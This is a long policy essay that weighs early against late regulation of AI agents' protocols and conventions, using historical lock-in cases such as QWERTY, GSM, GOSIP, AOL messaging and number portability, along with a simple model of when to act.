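Facebook has lasted much longer than Myspace and had more than three billion monthly users in 2025. Even so, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that its owner, Meta, did not hold a monopoly. TikTok reached the United States only in 2018, and by 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it each month, often alongside Meta's apps. Facebook has also changed a great deal. Americans now spend only 17% of their time there on posts from friends, which used to be its main attraction. A name can outlast the behaviour people associate with it, so judging lock-in by how long names survive exaggerates it. MCP, for instance, kept its name through the rebuild of July 2026.

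### How far the cases apply to AI agents

Fast AI agents shorten the time a pattern of behaviour takes to spread more than the time people need to organise a change. QWERTY took about 20 years to become the standard because people had to buy machines and learn to type, whereas agents could complete as many interactions in a day as the typewriter trade did in years. But companies and governments still have to agree on changes at roughly human speed. Moving the southern rails took 36 hours, but agreeing and preparing to move them took ten months, after decades of delays at the boundary. It would therefore be a mistake to set a deadline by scaling down QWERTY's 20 years in proportion to the agents' speed.

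A few companies supply most of the models, so changing agents' learned habits is more like the southern railways' change of gauge than the move to IPv6. These companies could agree on a date for retraining a bad habit out of their models. But the railways kept the savings for themselves, and competition law now limits what rivals may agree in private, so a regulator or standards body might have to host the talks. Ownership is much more scattered at the protocol layer, where thousands of firms run their own servers.

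Developers can also update hosted models remotely, whereas Sweden had to rebuild or buy about 7,500 buses when it switched to driving on the right. The slow move to IPv6 is a good reason not to expect too much from remote updates. Most phones and computers have supported IPv6 for over a decade, and software updates reach nearly all of them, yet the move is only half complete.

David's account of the typewriter suggests that agents' behaviour is most likely to become hard to change where people build around it. Manufacturers adapted keyboards to typists because changing keyboards was cheaper than retraining typists. With agents, it is often cheaper to change the model. If a model's haggling habit clashes with the wording of a million existing contracts, its developer will probably retrain the model. But if people write a million contracts around the habit, the contracts will help to keep it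 in place. Regulators might learn more from watching what firms build around agents' habits than from watching the habits alone.

Agents could keep it easy to switch marketplaces by trading in several at once, as people did by using several social networks. Switching would be harder if each marketplace kept its own reputation records and agents couldn't transfer them.

### The standards nobody remembers

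Historical examples of lock-in are a biased sample, because the famous cases are the ones that lasted. Suppose that industries adopt 1,000 standards, of which 50 last a century and 950 are replaced. If historians write about 20 of the 50 and five of the 950, 80% of their examples will have lasted, compared with 5% of all the standards. David warned that the QWERTY story "does not establish how much of the world works this way". Liebowitz and Margolis point to standards and products that were replaced, such as the operating system CP/M, which lost to DOS, which then lost to Windows.

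The successful reversals that people remember are a selected sample too. Sweden's is famous because a country with two million vehicles changed the side of the road it drove on in one morning. Baldwin lists seven countries that switched earlier, including Canada, Portugal and Argentina, but few people have heard of those changes. Switching sides may be easier than people assume, at least for a country with few vehicles.

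Selection can also hide lock-in, because people can recognise a bad standard only if they have an alternative to compare it with. Economists could argue about QWERTY only because Dvorak and others had designed other layouts. If a standard took hold so early that nobody developed a rival, it would never appear on a list of bad outcomes. This weakens the argument of Hossain and Morgan, who ran the platform experiment and concluded from the lack of real examples that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

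A fairer test would follow a complete set of standards from the start. Researchers could list every agent protocol that companies launched in 2025 and 2026, including little-used ones, and check each year which had changed, which had disappeared, and which their users could no longer do without. They would need to make the list before the winners are known, which is still possible for some kinds of agent protocol.

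## Whether early intervention has worked better than late correction

The agent protocols that people can't do without will already be hard to change by the time researchers know which ones they are. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't foresee what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

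Policy analysts call this the Collingridge dilemma, and some treat it as a reason to act early. Collingridge instead wanted governments and firms to take small steps, limit the damage from each mistake, and prefer technologies that stay easy to correct.

Paul David, who made QWERTY famous among economists, gave three warnings about standards policy in the mid-1980s. The period in which a modest push can change the outcome is short. Governments have the most power at the start of that period, when they know least. And if they back the wrong standard, the people who followed them are left with equipment that nobody supports. David called these problems narrow windows, blind giants and angry orphans. He advised that governments should sometimes stop any one standard from getting too far ahead while they learn more, even if that means some loss of efficiency.

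### Choosing a standard before the market does

European governments settled on a digital mobile phone standard, GSM, before anyone could buy a phone that used it. A European directive reserved radio frequencies for GSM in 1987, and the first networks opened in the early 1990s. *Standards in Wireless Telephone Networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) contrasts this with North America, where operators could choose among four digital standards, including GSM. A European could take a phone abroad and expect it to work, while an American who changed operator often needed a new one. But leaving the choice to firms avoids costly coordination and makes it easier to adapt to rapid technical change (Tan, 2001, *Comparison of Wireless Standards-Setting*).

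*Entry, standards and competition* compares countries and found that standardisation brought digital service sooner and helped it spread faster. It also found that such comparisons can be badly biased, because countries don't launch a new technology at random times.

Comparing only Europe with the United States gives even weaker evidence. Americans paid for the mobile calls they received and had cheap landlines, so they had less reason to buy a mobile phone, whatever the standard. American operators also achieved nearly nationwide coverage with three of the four standards, without a mandate. The two sides had also swapped policies since the 1980s, when the United States required a single analogue standard and European countries used several incompatible ones.

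There is better evidence that starting late set countries back. In *The Evolution of Markets Under Entry and Standards Regulation*, Gruber and Verboven studied mobile markets worldwide from 1981 to 1997 and found that countries that issued their first licences late caught up slowly and only in part. But this finding is about when governments opened the market, not when they picked a standard. If anything, it counts against holding AI agents back until officials have found the right protocol.

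Europe may also have benefited because the United States had not settled on one standard. Europe's standard for the next generation of phones, Wideband CDMA, built on the CDMA technique that some American operators had adopted in the 1990s. If the United States had also required GSM, those operators would have had far less chance to show that CDMA worked. A mandate is therefore less risky when others are still trying alternatives.

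The US government made a similar choice for computer networks, and it failed. In September 1986, representatives of 19 government organisations began work on a common set of network standards, according to *History of Computer Communications*. They chose OSI, a family of protocols from the International Organization for Standardization. The resulting rule, GOSIP, became a federal standard in February 1989. The *GOSIP Overview* says that from August 1990, agencies had to specify OSI whenever they bought new network products or made major upgrades.

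According to a passage quoted in Ricker's *GOSIP & compliance* (2022), the GOSIP rule covered only purchases and didn't forbid products built on TCP/IP, the internet's protocols. An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI products and still use TCP/IP. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) updated the standard, but in May 1995 the government approved a replacement that let agencies choose other protocols. By then, computer makers had spent years building OSI products that few people wanted. There is no reliable total for what this cost.

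Whether GOSIP was early is debatable. The ARPANET had moved to TCP/IP in January 1983, more than three and a half years before the first GOSIP meeting and over seven years before the rule took effect. Federal agencies already had a lot of TCP/IP equipment. The officials were trying to displace a standard that worked, though they thought they were choosing one for a new field. European governments had an easier task with GSM, because they controlled the radio frequencies and could keep rival systems off them.

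### A condition on instant messaging

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried something narrower in January 2001, when it approved the merger of America Online (AOL) with the media company Time Warner. AOL ran the most popular instant-messaging services and had blocked rivals' attempts to connect with them. The FCC feared that AOL would go on to dominate video messaging once it had Time Warner's fast cable lines. It therefore barred the merged company from offering new video features in its messaging software over those lines until it had done one of three things, which the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) sets out:

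- adopt a recognised standard for exchanging messages with other services;
- sign a contract to exchange messages with one significant competitor, and with two more within 180 days;
- give clear evidence that circumstances had changed and the ban no longer served the public.

AOL Time Warner argued that circumstances had changed, and the FCC lifted the ban in the summer of 2003. AOL's share of users had fallen from 75.3% in March 2000 to 61.5% that December, just before the ban, and then to 58.5% by February 2003. It lost nearly 14 percentage points in the nine months before the ban and only three in the 26 months after it. The company that collected the figures had changed its method in between, so the smaller drop is uncertain, but the ban can't have caused most of AOL's decline, which clearly came before it.

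The ban didn't open AOL's network either, and it may have made opening it less likely. FCC chairman Michael Powell, who had opposed the ban from the beginning, pointed out in *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* that Microsoft and Yahoo were already offering video chat. Agreeing to connect with AOL would have freed it to compete with them.

Two of the five commissioners wanted to keep the ban. They replied in *Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting* that AOL still had more users than all its rivals combined, and that the majority had done little analysis of what would happen next. Their criticism of the analysis was fair, but the market didn't tip towards AOL after the ban ended. People moved to social networks and phone apps, and AOL's messenger closed in 2017.

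Part of the dispute was about the fifth of AOL's users who also had another messaging service. The telephone company BellSouth thought this showed the harm AOL was doing, since people needed several services to reach all their friends. The FCC took it as a sign that nobody was locked in. Both could be true, because running two messaging programs was a nuisance, but it was free and let AOL's rivals keep competing.

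The condition's best feature was probably that it was temporary. It would have expired in January 2006, and AOL could apply to end it sooner. The FCC's forecast turned out to be wrong, or at least unnecessary, and the agency lifted the condition after 30 months.

### Corrections after the market had settled

Number portability lets people keep their phone number when they change operator. American mobile operators had to offer it from November 2003, 20 years after the country's first commercial mobile service. The economist Minjung Park estimated in 2011 that the requirement cut prices by about 1% on the plans with the fewest minutes, 5% on medium plans and 7% on the largest. Businesses had been able to move their toll-free numbers since 1993, and Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI reduced their margins on toll-free contracts as this took effect.

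These estimates are imperfect because mobile prices were already falling, and no large part of the country went without portability long enough to provide a good comparison group. Still, they suggest that a government can lower switching costs two decades late. This was possible because nobody had to replace a network. Operators needed a shared database to direct calls to the right company, and customers didn't have to do anything. Rules that let people move an agent's saved instructions or reputation to another provider might work similarly, as long as somebody had kept the records.

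Browser choice screens have a more mixed record. In March 2010, under a settlement with the European Commission, Microsoft began showing European Windows users a list of browsers. By then, Internet Explorer had been the standard Windows browser for over a decade. People had downloaded 84 million browsers through the screen by November, according to the Commission, but many of those people might have switched anyway. StatCounter, which measures web use, put Google Chrome's share of browser use that December at nearly 15% in Europe and nearly 13% in North America, where Windows users saw no choice screen.

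A mistake by Microsoft provided better evidence. From May 2011 to July 2012, a version of Windows left out the browser choice screen, and about 15 million people never saw it. Mozilla reported that the affected Firefox downloads fell by 63% and recovered once Microsoft had fixed the problem. So the screen did influence what people installed, though Mozilla had an interest in showing that it did. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports and took over a year to find out that the screen was missing. It fined Microsoft €561 million.

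The EU's Digital Markets Act brought browser choice screens to phones in March 2024. Mozilla later reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones had risen by 99% in Germany and 111% in France, though from a small base, and Apple's Safari remained far ahead. Comparing EU countries with similar ones outside the EU would be more informative than a browser maker's own totals.

A choice screen is also useful only if competing products still exist. Firefox and Opera survived the years when Internet Explorer had over 90% of the market, partly because anyone could install them and visit the same websites.

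These late corrections may look better than the early interventions for a reason unrelated to timing. Regulators who act late mostly do so where harm has already appeared, so they rarely waste effort on a problem that doesn't exist, which is a greater risk for regulators who act early.

### What models of delay leave out

The most cited estimates of the cost of delay come from climate economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy with clean and dirty technologies that can replace each other. Researchers work on whichever is more profitable and build on earlier inventions. Dirty technology starts ahead, so it attracts all the research and moves further ahead. A temporary subsidy can turn researchers towards clean technology, and once clean technology has caught up, they keep working on it without the subsidy. The process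 is very close to the one in Arthur's market, except that a technology's lead grows through inventions instead of purchases.

While clean technology catches up, the economy grows more slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by the number of periods, *T*, that the economy needs to grow as much as it would otherwise have grown in one. If research improves both technologies equally fast, their formula reduces to

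*T* = ln[((1 + *g*)ᵏ − 1)*r*ᵏ + 1] / (*k* ln(1 + *g*)), rounded up.

Here *g* is growth per period, *r* is how many times more productive dirty technology is, and *k* is larger when the two technologies are closer substitutes. Suppose each period is five years, *g* is 10% and *k* is 4/3, which matches the weaker of the two degrees of substitution tested. If dirty technology is twice as productive when the policy begins, *T* is three periods. If it is four times as productive, *T* is five. At 2% growth a year, the gap takes about 35 years of inaction to double from twofold to fourfold.

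They also estimated the total cost of delay, as a percentage cut in consumption compared with acting at once:

| Delay | Close substitutes, 0.1% discount rate | Close substitutes, 1.5% | Weaker substitutes, 0.1% | Weaker substitutes, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

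The discount rate is how much less welfare counts for each year it lies in the future. Waiting ten years costs over 200 times as much under one set of assumptions as under another, whereas extending the delay from ten years to 30 raises the cost at most fivefold. A decade's delay hardly matters in the last column, because the best policy there wouldn't turn research towards clean technology until about year 50.

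The model also assumes that the government knows from the start which technology is clean, a certainty that real governments lack. The government therefore learns nothing by waiting, and delay can only be a loss. That assumption is reasonable for coal and wind, but it leaves out the information half of Collingridge's dilemma. Nobody can yet sort AI agents' bargaining habits into harmless and harmful nearly as confidently.

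*Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* has the same limitation but compares actual dates. In its simulations, a world that had begun cutting emissions in 1980 to stay within 2°C would have taken 50 years to reach annual costs of 3% of world output, while one that began in 2020 would get there within five. The delay mainly shortened the time to adjust, as the central estimates of peak cost were closer, at 13% and 16%, with wide ranges around both.

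Evidence from real firms supports part of the theory. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied car-industry patents across 80 countries. Carmakers sell in different mixes of countries, so a change in one country's fuel tax affects some firms more than others. Firms facing higher fuel prices produced more clean patents (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and fewer dirty ones (combustion engines). Firms also tended to produce more clean patents if they had a history of them or if their inventors worked near other clean innovators, and the same was true of dirty patents.

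The patents are good evidence of path dependence, but prices could still change firms' direction after a century of combustion engines. The patents don't directly measure how much more a late correction costs than an early one.

### When fixing a mistake late costs no more

Software engineers have long believed that a mistake takes far more work to fix the later someone finds it. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to a 1981 book, which drew on large projects from the 1970s. The paper then tested the belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged when each mistake arose, when they fixed it and how long the fix took.

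Developers took a median of 13 minutes to fix a mistake in a program's requirements if they caught it in the first review, and 33 minutes if they caught it when joining the parts of the program together. Times varied so much that this difference wasn't statistically significant. Menzies and colleagues compared 31 combinations of stages, and only one stood out. Planning mistakes took 24 minutes to fix in the first tests of the code, three times as long as in the first review. Older reports had given increases of 37 to 250 times.

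The projects were mostly small. The median team had six people and worked for 61 days, using a method that involves careful reviews and a trained coach. More importantly, the data stop before release, so nobody outside the project had built anything on the faulty code. Participants from Toshiba and IBM have reported ratios above 100 for mistakes found after delivery in large projects, but didn't publish the underlying figures.

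For AI agents, this suggests that the age of a bad habit matters less than how much other companies have built around it.

### False alarms and laws that stay too long

Whether acting early is cheaper depends on how often warnings are right and how much more a late fix costs. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings about new technologies and can't tell which are sound. Acting on all of them early, at $1 million each, costs $100 million. If 20 are sound, waiting and fixing only those is cheaper unless each late fix costs more than $5 million. With a threefold rise in cost, like the one that stood out in the software projects, acting early is cheaper only if more than a third of warnings are sound. With a hundredfold rise, it is cheaper if more than one in 100 are sound. Any harm done during the wait lowers these thresholds.

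A study by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) examined 88 cases and found only four false alarms, one of them the American response to swine flu in 1976. This does not necessarily mean that about 95% of early warnings are right.

But the 88 cases were ones that somebody had already called a false alarm, not a sample of early warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner ruled most of them out, because the risk was real, because scientists still disagreed about it, or because no regulator had acted on the warning. Their count is good evidence that critics of regulation cry "false alarm" too readily. It can't show how often warnings are right, because the list leaves out sound warnings that nobody disputed and mistaken ones that everybody forgot. Some of the unresolved cases may also turn out to be false alarms.

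Early laws can also become hard to change. The 1987 directive that launched GSM reserved certain frequencies for GSM alone. When operators later wanted to use those frequencies for 3G, GSM's faster successor, they had to wait until European lawmakers amended the directive in 2009, years after the restriction had served its purpose.

A worse example comes from the United States, where in 1986 Congress let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive at the time, and mail left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Thirty years later, when people routinely kept their old email, the House of Representatives voted 419–0 to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate. Unlike this law, an unpopular convention among AI agents could be changed without a Senate majority.

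### Which kinds of early action have done best

Choosing a standard for the industry has the most uneven record. It probably helped with GSM, where governments controlled the frequencies and no digital rival had yet spread. It failed with OSI, because agencies could ignore the choice and already had TCP/IP, which worked. MCP's position in late 2026 is much closer to TCP/IP's in 1986. A government that required AI agents to use a different protocol would be trying to displace a standard that thousands of servers already use, and it has no equivalent of radio frequencies to withhold.

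Minimum requirements have worked better when they applied to every company and called for a result that customers could use, as number portability did. The condition on AOL applied to one company and gave its rivals a reason not to cooperate. But portability came late, so it is weak evidence that the same rule would have worked early. The rule may well have been easier to design once regulators could see what was keeping customers from leaving.

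Keeping options open has the strongest case overall, although its benefits are the hardest to measure. American operators' freedom to choose let CDMA develop, and open websites kept other browsers in use until regulators acted. The approach has drawbacks, since Americans put up with incompatible phones for years. A government could also keep options open actively, by giving each early rule an expiry date, as the FCC did, or by paying for trials of a protocol that is falling behind, which is close to what David recommended.

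The strongest candidates for early action are requirements to keep information that nobody could recreate later, such as which firm an agent is acting for. Regulators managed to add phone number portability after 20 years because operators still knew who held each number. A record-keeping rule could also leave the choice of protocol open, so officials wouldn't need to predict which one will become standard.

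## How much time policymakers have

Even before it is clear which protocol will win, officials can require companies to record whom an agent acts for. Most other measures require officials to make a choice of that kind, so the Collingridge dilemma applies. A short calculation shows the tradeoff between learning more by waiting and acting while change is easier. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast knowledge grows or how fast change becomes harder for AI agents.

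### A simple model of when to act

Suppose a government must choose between two measures. The right one is worth +1 and the wrong one −1, and at first the government has no idea which is which. Two things change while it waits:

- The chance that change is still feasible falls at a rate *L*, so after *t* years it is exp(−*Lt*).
- The chance of picking the wrong measure starts at ½ and falls at a rate *M*, so after *t* years it is ½ exp(−*Mt*).

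A choice is worth the chance that it is right minus the chance that it is wrong, which comes to 1 − exp(−*Mt*). Multiplying by the chance that change is still feasible gives the value of acting at time *t*:

*V*(*t*) = exp(−*Lt*) × (1 − exp(−*Mt*))

This is zero at the start, when the choice is a coin toss. It falls back towards zero in the distant future, when the government knows the answer but can no longer use it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

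*t* = (1/*M*) ln(1 + *M*/*L*)

If *M* is 0.5 a year, the chance of a mistake halves about every 17 months. The best date then depends on how fast the pattern hardens:

| *L*, per year | Best date | Chance that change is still feasible | Chance of choosing correctly | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 years | 70% | 92% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5 months | 41% | 60% | 0.08 |

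Fast hardening calls for acting sooner, but it also makes acting less worthwhile. In the last row, a government with perfect timing would still choose wrongly 40% of the time, and would probably be too late anyway. The exact date matters less than one might expect, since waiting half or twice as long as is best loses between 15% and 26% of the value.

The value at the best date depends only on the ratio of *M* to *L*. Doubling the speed of learning or halving the speed of hardening would raise the value in the last row from 0.08 to 0.15. But the best date stays at about five months with faster learning and moves to ten with slower hardening, so slower hardening would help a government more if it can't act within five months.

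Mistakes are often cheaper than this model assumes, because the government can undo them. If a wrong choice costs only a fraction *c* of what a right one gains, the best date becomes

*t* = (1/*M*) ln[½(1 + *c*)(1 + *M*/*L*)]

and if the formula gives a negative number, the government should act at once. With *c* at one-fifth, the best date moves from 3.6 years to 2.6 in the first row and from 1.4 years to about four months in the second. In the third row, the government should act immediately. Knowing more at the outset has a similar effect. A government that was already 80% sure of the right measure should act at once in the second row, even if it couldn't undo a mistake.

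The weakest part of the model is its assumption that rates are constant. Arthur's market hardens as interactions accumulate, so a busier market hardens sooner. Other patterns may stay easy to change for years and then become much harder to change within months, as firms start writing contracts that rely on them. Officials also learn nothing by waiting unless somebody is studying the problem.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

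Economists disagree about how a government should handle a new technology whose harms it doesn't yet know, and much of the disagreement is about where knowledge comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that could spread to every industry and might cause a disaster. In its numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half of the industries using the technology can't give it up, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

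On these numbers, only about 3% of industries should be using the technology after 20 years, and full adoption should take about 40. If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because its potential for damage grows with its abilities. Where the damage would be small, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead. Firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is to let low-risk industries adopt freely and make the others wait until a set date.

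The 40-year figure is not a timetable for AI agents. It also depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) drops this assumption, and the advice can then reverse, because if people discover harm only by using the technology, a wider trial reveals it sooner.

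Suppose a technology brings $1 million of benefits a year, and there is a 40% chance that it also does $3 million of harm a year. Using it for one year loses $200,000 on average. But if that year reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then stop, there is a 60% chance of gaining another $1 million in the second year, so the trial gains $400,000 on average. If people can't stop, there is also a 40% chance of losing $2 million in the second year, and the trial loses $400,000 on average. If the chance of harm were slightly lower, at 35%, a trial covering about half the market would gain around $100,000 on average even if nobody could undo it.

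Gans points out that laboratory tests may miss what happens once everyone has adjusted to a technology. This is a serious limitation for studying collective behaviour. Agents are already hard to test, and Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing methods are poorly suited to systems that act over long periods. Simulations of large groups of agents could fill some of the gap, but so far they have mostly covered simple games.

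This disagreement matters in the timing model. If slower adoption halves the speed of hardening but doesn't affect the speed of learning, the government's decision becomes more valuable. If it halves both speeds, the best date for the decision is twice as far away, but the decision is worth the same when that date comes.

The best choice also depends on how patient the policymaker is. In 2007 the economists Luís Cabral and Tobias Kretschmer extended Arthur's model of a market to include a policymaker who is unsure which of two standards is better. An impatient policymaker does best to back the leading standard, since today's users gain from joining the larger group. A patient one may do better to support the standard that is behind. For agent protocols, an impatient policymaker would endorse MCP, while a patient one would help fund an alternative, much as Paul David advised in the 1980s.

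### How fast each layer hardens

A convention among AI agents can form after a few dozen interactions per agent, which might take minutes. But the model's *L* measures how fast people lose the ability to change a convention, which could happen far more slowly. A developer that runs all the agents involved can retrain or replace the AI model next year about as easily as today. An *L* of 0.1 or lower seems a reasonable guess for such conventions, so policymakers could wait three or four years. In the naming-game simulations, early chance events also stopped affecting the outcome in groups above a certain size, so there was no early opportunity to miss.

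The guess would be wrong for conventions that involve many developers, or that other firms have come to rely on. For example, if standard contracts assumed that AI systems haggle in a particular way, policymakers would have reason to act sooner.

Protocols probably harden faster. Suppose the clock started with MCP's rebuild on 28 July 2026. If *L* is 0.5, the best date is in mid-December 2027, after two more scheduled releases. If *L* is 2, the best date is in early January 2027, just before the mid-January deadline for getting a proposal into the March release. There is not enough evidence to choose between these values. For identity and record-keeping, though, officials can already judge much better than a coin toss, because they know that nobody can recreate missing records. This favours acting at the next opportunity.

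Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right gives a rough value of *L* for human habits and law. The estimated cost of switching doubled about every four and a half years. If the chance of a change fell at the same rate as its cost rose, *L* would be about 0.15 and the best date would be almost three years away. But the model fits Sweden's own case poorly. Sweden switched some 40 years after the first bill, when this value of *L* would have put the chance of success at about one in 400. The model leaves out the growth in the benefits of switching, which had risen along with the cost.

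### How long policy takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The law came into force in August 2024, and its first bans applied in February 2025, 45 months after the proposal. Most of the other rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

A fixed delay between deciding and taking effect doesn't change the best date to decide. It lowers what the decision is worth, since the pattern keeps hardening in the meantime:

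| Time from start to effect | Value left if *L* = 0.1 | If *L* = 0.5 | If *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months, as for MCP's rebuild | 90% | 58% | 11% |
| 45 months, as for the AI Act's first bans | 69% | 15% | Under 0.1% |

Legislation on this timetable could still do a lot to change slow-moving habits, but it would retain little of its value for protocols. Slow legislatures also have a reason to favour slower adoption, even if learning slows just as much, because halving *L* from 0.5 to 0.25 would leave 39% of the value after 45 months instead of 15%.

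Lawmakers can keep learning while a bill is in progress. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models before passing it. A faster process would have produced a law without those rules.

Standards bodies can start more quickly. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began on 17 February, and the US agency took comments on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about agent identity and authorisation until 2 April. Both deadlines fell well before MCP's July revision, so in principle the comments could have influenced it. NIST can spread a good idea within months, but it is producing voluntary guidelines for industry-led standards and has no power to make anyone adopt them.

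### Where a deadline of 6–18 months comes from

People who call for early action seldom give a date, and SIPRI's essay doesn't. Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) was more specific, saying in October 2025 that "the next 6-18 months are a decisive period". That period ends between April 2026 and April 2027, so most of it has passed.

The deadline concerns how people use AI, such as how far they trust it and whether they check its answers. It doesn't cover protocols or conventions between agents. The passage cites the rapid growth in users as support but gives no calculation. The surrounding argument is that casual use becomes habit, organisations build routines around the habit, and the routines become hard to change. That is plausible, but each step could take months or years.

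The consultancy's historical comparisons suggest a longer period. It says smartphones made constant availability normal "within a decade", and QWERTY took about 20 years to become the standard. Rapid growth in AI use is also ambiguous evidence of how much time is left. In a 2024 Microsoft survey that the Behavioural Insights Team cites, 46% of people using generative AI at work had started within the previous six months. Many of them can't have had very fixed habits yet, though they may have been copying colleagues who did.

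With *M* at 0.5, the timing model gives a best date of 6 to 18 months only if *L* is between about 0.45 and 1.8. That range requires habits to harden roughly three to eleven times as fast as the Swedish road figures imply. This could be true, since offices change faster than roads. Researchers could test it by asking the same firms every six months what it would cost to change how their staff use AI. If the firms' estimates doubled within a year, the warning would look about right.

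### What people want governments to do now

Several proposals from autumn 2026 would let people trace an agent's actions back to a person. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) want people to be able to check which agent is acting, for whom, with what permission and for how long, and to withdraw that permission. Developers are working on parts of this separately in MCP, A2A and proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Komaitis and Chowdhury want them to agree on a common principle of verifiable delegation, so that a chain of agents doesn't hide who is responsible. Komaitis and Chowdhury also want agents from different companies to work together, so that nobody depends on one company's agent to use the internet.

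This proposal mainly concerns protocols, the layer where delay may do the most damage. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses similar measures and adds shared systems for shaping how agents interact and for detecting and repairing harm.

Others concentrate on what agents do while running. Signé and Yee Amezaga discuss practical oversight in *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, a Brookings Institution article. According to 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), they want regulators to look beyond a model's output and ask what the system did, why it was allowed to do it and who is responsible. They recommend checks at several points during a task, with logs, a way to escalate problems, and redress for people who are harmed. They also want people affected by agents to have a say, including those who never use one.

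Automated checks, unlike human reviewers, could keep up with agents that finish a job in seconds. But 虎嗅网 points out that such checks look for known violations, so somebody has to oversee the checking system too. A pattern made up of 10,000 bargains could pass every check if each bargain is permitted on its own.

Bariach and Law address that gap more directly. They argue that developers and governments should invest as much in the conditions under which agents meet as in making each model behave well. In their fishing example, better captains wouldn't be enough, and someone would have to change the harbour's incentives. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026), one of the naming-game researchers, adds a problem of consent. People authorise their own agents' bargains, but not the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of them. Baronchelli would divide the power to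 deal with this among several institutions instead of giving it to a single ruler.

These are good descriptions of what is missing, but they don't yet specify which incentives to change or which powers each institution should hold. In the model's terms, the officials would still be close to choosing at random.

### The case for holding off

The most direct argument against regulating now is that too few people know what to regulate. A research agenda from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, lists 12 main questions about governing agents and 45 narrower ones, and suggests monitoring and test environments as a first step. A government that legislated before anyone had answered these questions would be guessing, and might well require something useless or harmful.

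Rules can also become outdated before they take effect. A law based on SIPRI's 2025 description of agents would have been out of date within months, but firms would have kept paying to comply with it. If every country wrote its own law, firms working across borders would have to comply with all of them.

Fear of liability can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. If useful agents are never built for the same reason, nobody will notice the loss, and people will also miss what they would have learned from using them.

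Supporters of this position usually prefer voluntary arrangements. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes an October agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation, though it leaves some questions open. Speakers at a session reported in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus* also preferred voluntary standards based on consensus. Such standards can be quick to revise, and the people who write them know the software. MCP's maintainers corrected their basic design in 13 months, less than a third of the time the first parts of the AI Act took.

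This case is strong for bargaining habits and other conventions, where a developer can usually fix a mistake later and officials can't yet say what a mistake would look like. It is weaker where people don't know they are being harmed, like the employees with the weaker model in Anthropic's market, because developers then hear no complaints. It is weakest for identity and records, because a voluntary record-keeping standard would leave gaps wherever a firm chose not to take part, as email's sender checks did while they were optional.

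### Measures that buy time

Some measures are useful even to a government that hasn't decided what it wants. They slow hardening, make mistakes cheaper or speed up learning:

| Measure | Layer it reaches | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Review or expiry dates | Human habits and law | Makes mistakes cheaper |
| Notice periods | Protocols, and people's reliance on a model | Makes change easier to plan |
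| Replaceable components | Protocols, and some conventions | Slows hardening |
| Variety of models | Conventions | Keeps alternatives in use |
| Tests at several population sizes | Conventions | Speeds up learning |

An expiry date for a rule is better than a review date, because a legislature doesn't have to act on a review. The FCC's condition on AOL had an expiry date, unlike the 1986 email law. A rule for AI agents might expire after three years unless lawmakers renewed it. Record-keeping rules should be exempt, because a gap in the records would be permanent.

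Notice periods, such as MCP's 12-month minimum, give people time to prepare for a change, but they also keep faults in place for longer. A rule requiring notice therefore needs an exception for urgent problems. Notice would be useful for additions as well as removals. If a supplier plans to give a million agents the same default setting, a few weeks' warning would let others test it before the agents start to influence one another.

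Components are easier to replace if each does one job and communicates with the rest through a published interface. A firm that keeps its permission checks separate from its agents' model can change either without rebuilding the other. Similarly, users can change providers more easily if they can take their memory and reputation records with them. Replaceable parts may still stay in use, as happened with the old MCP servers, so buyers could ask suppliers to demonstrate a switch before signing a contract. Governments could do this when making their own purchases, without passing a law.

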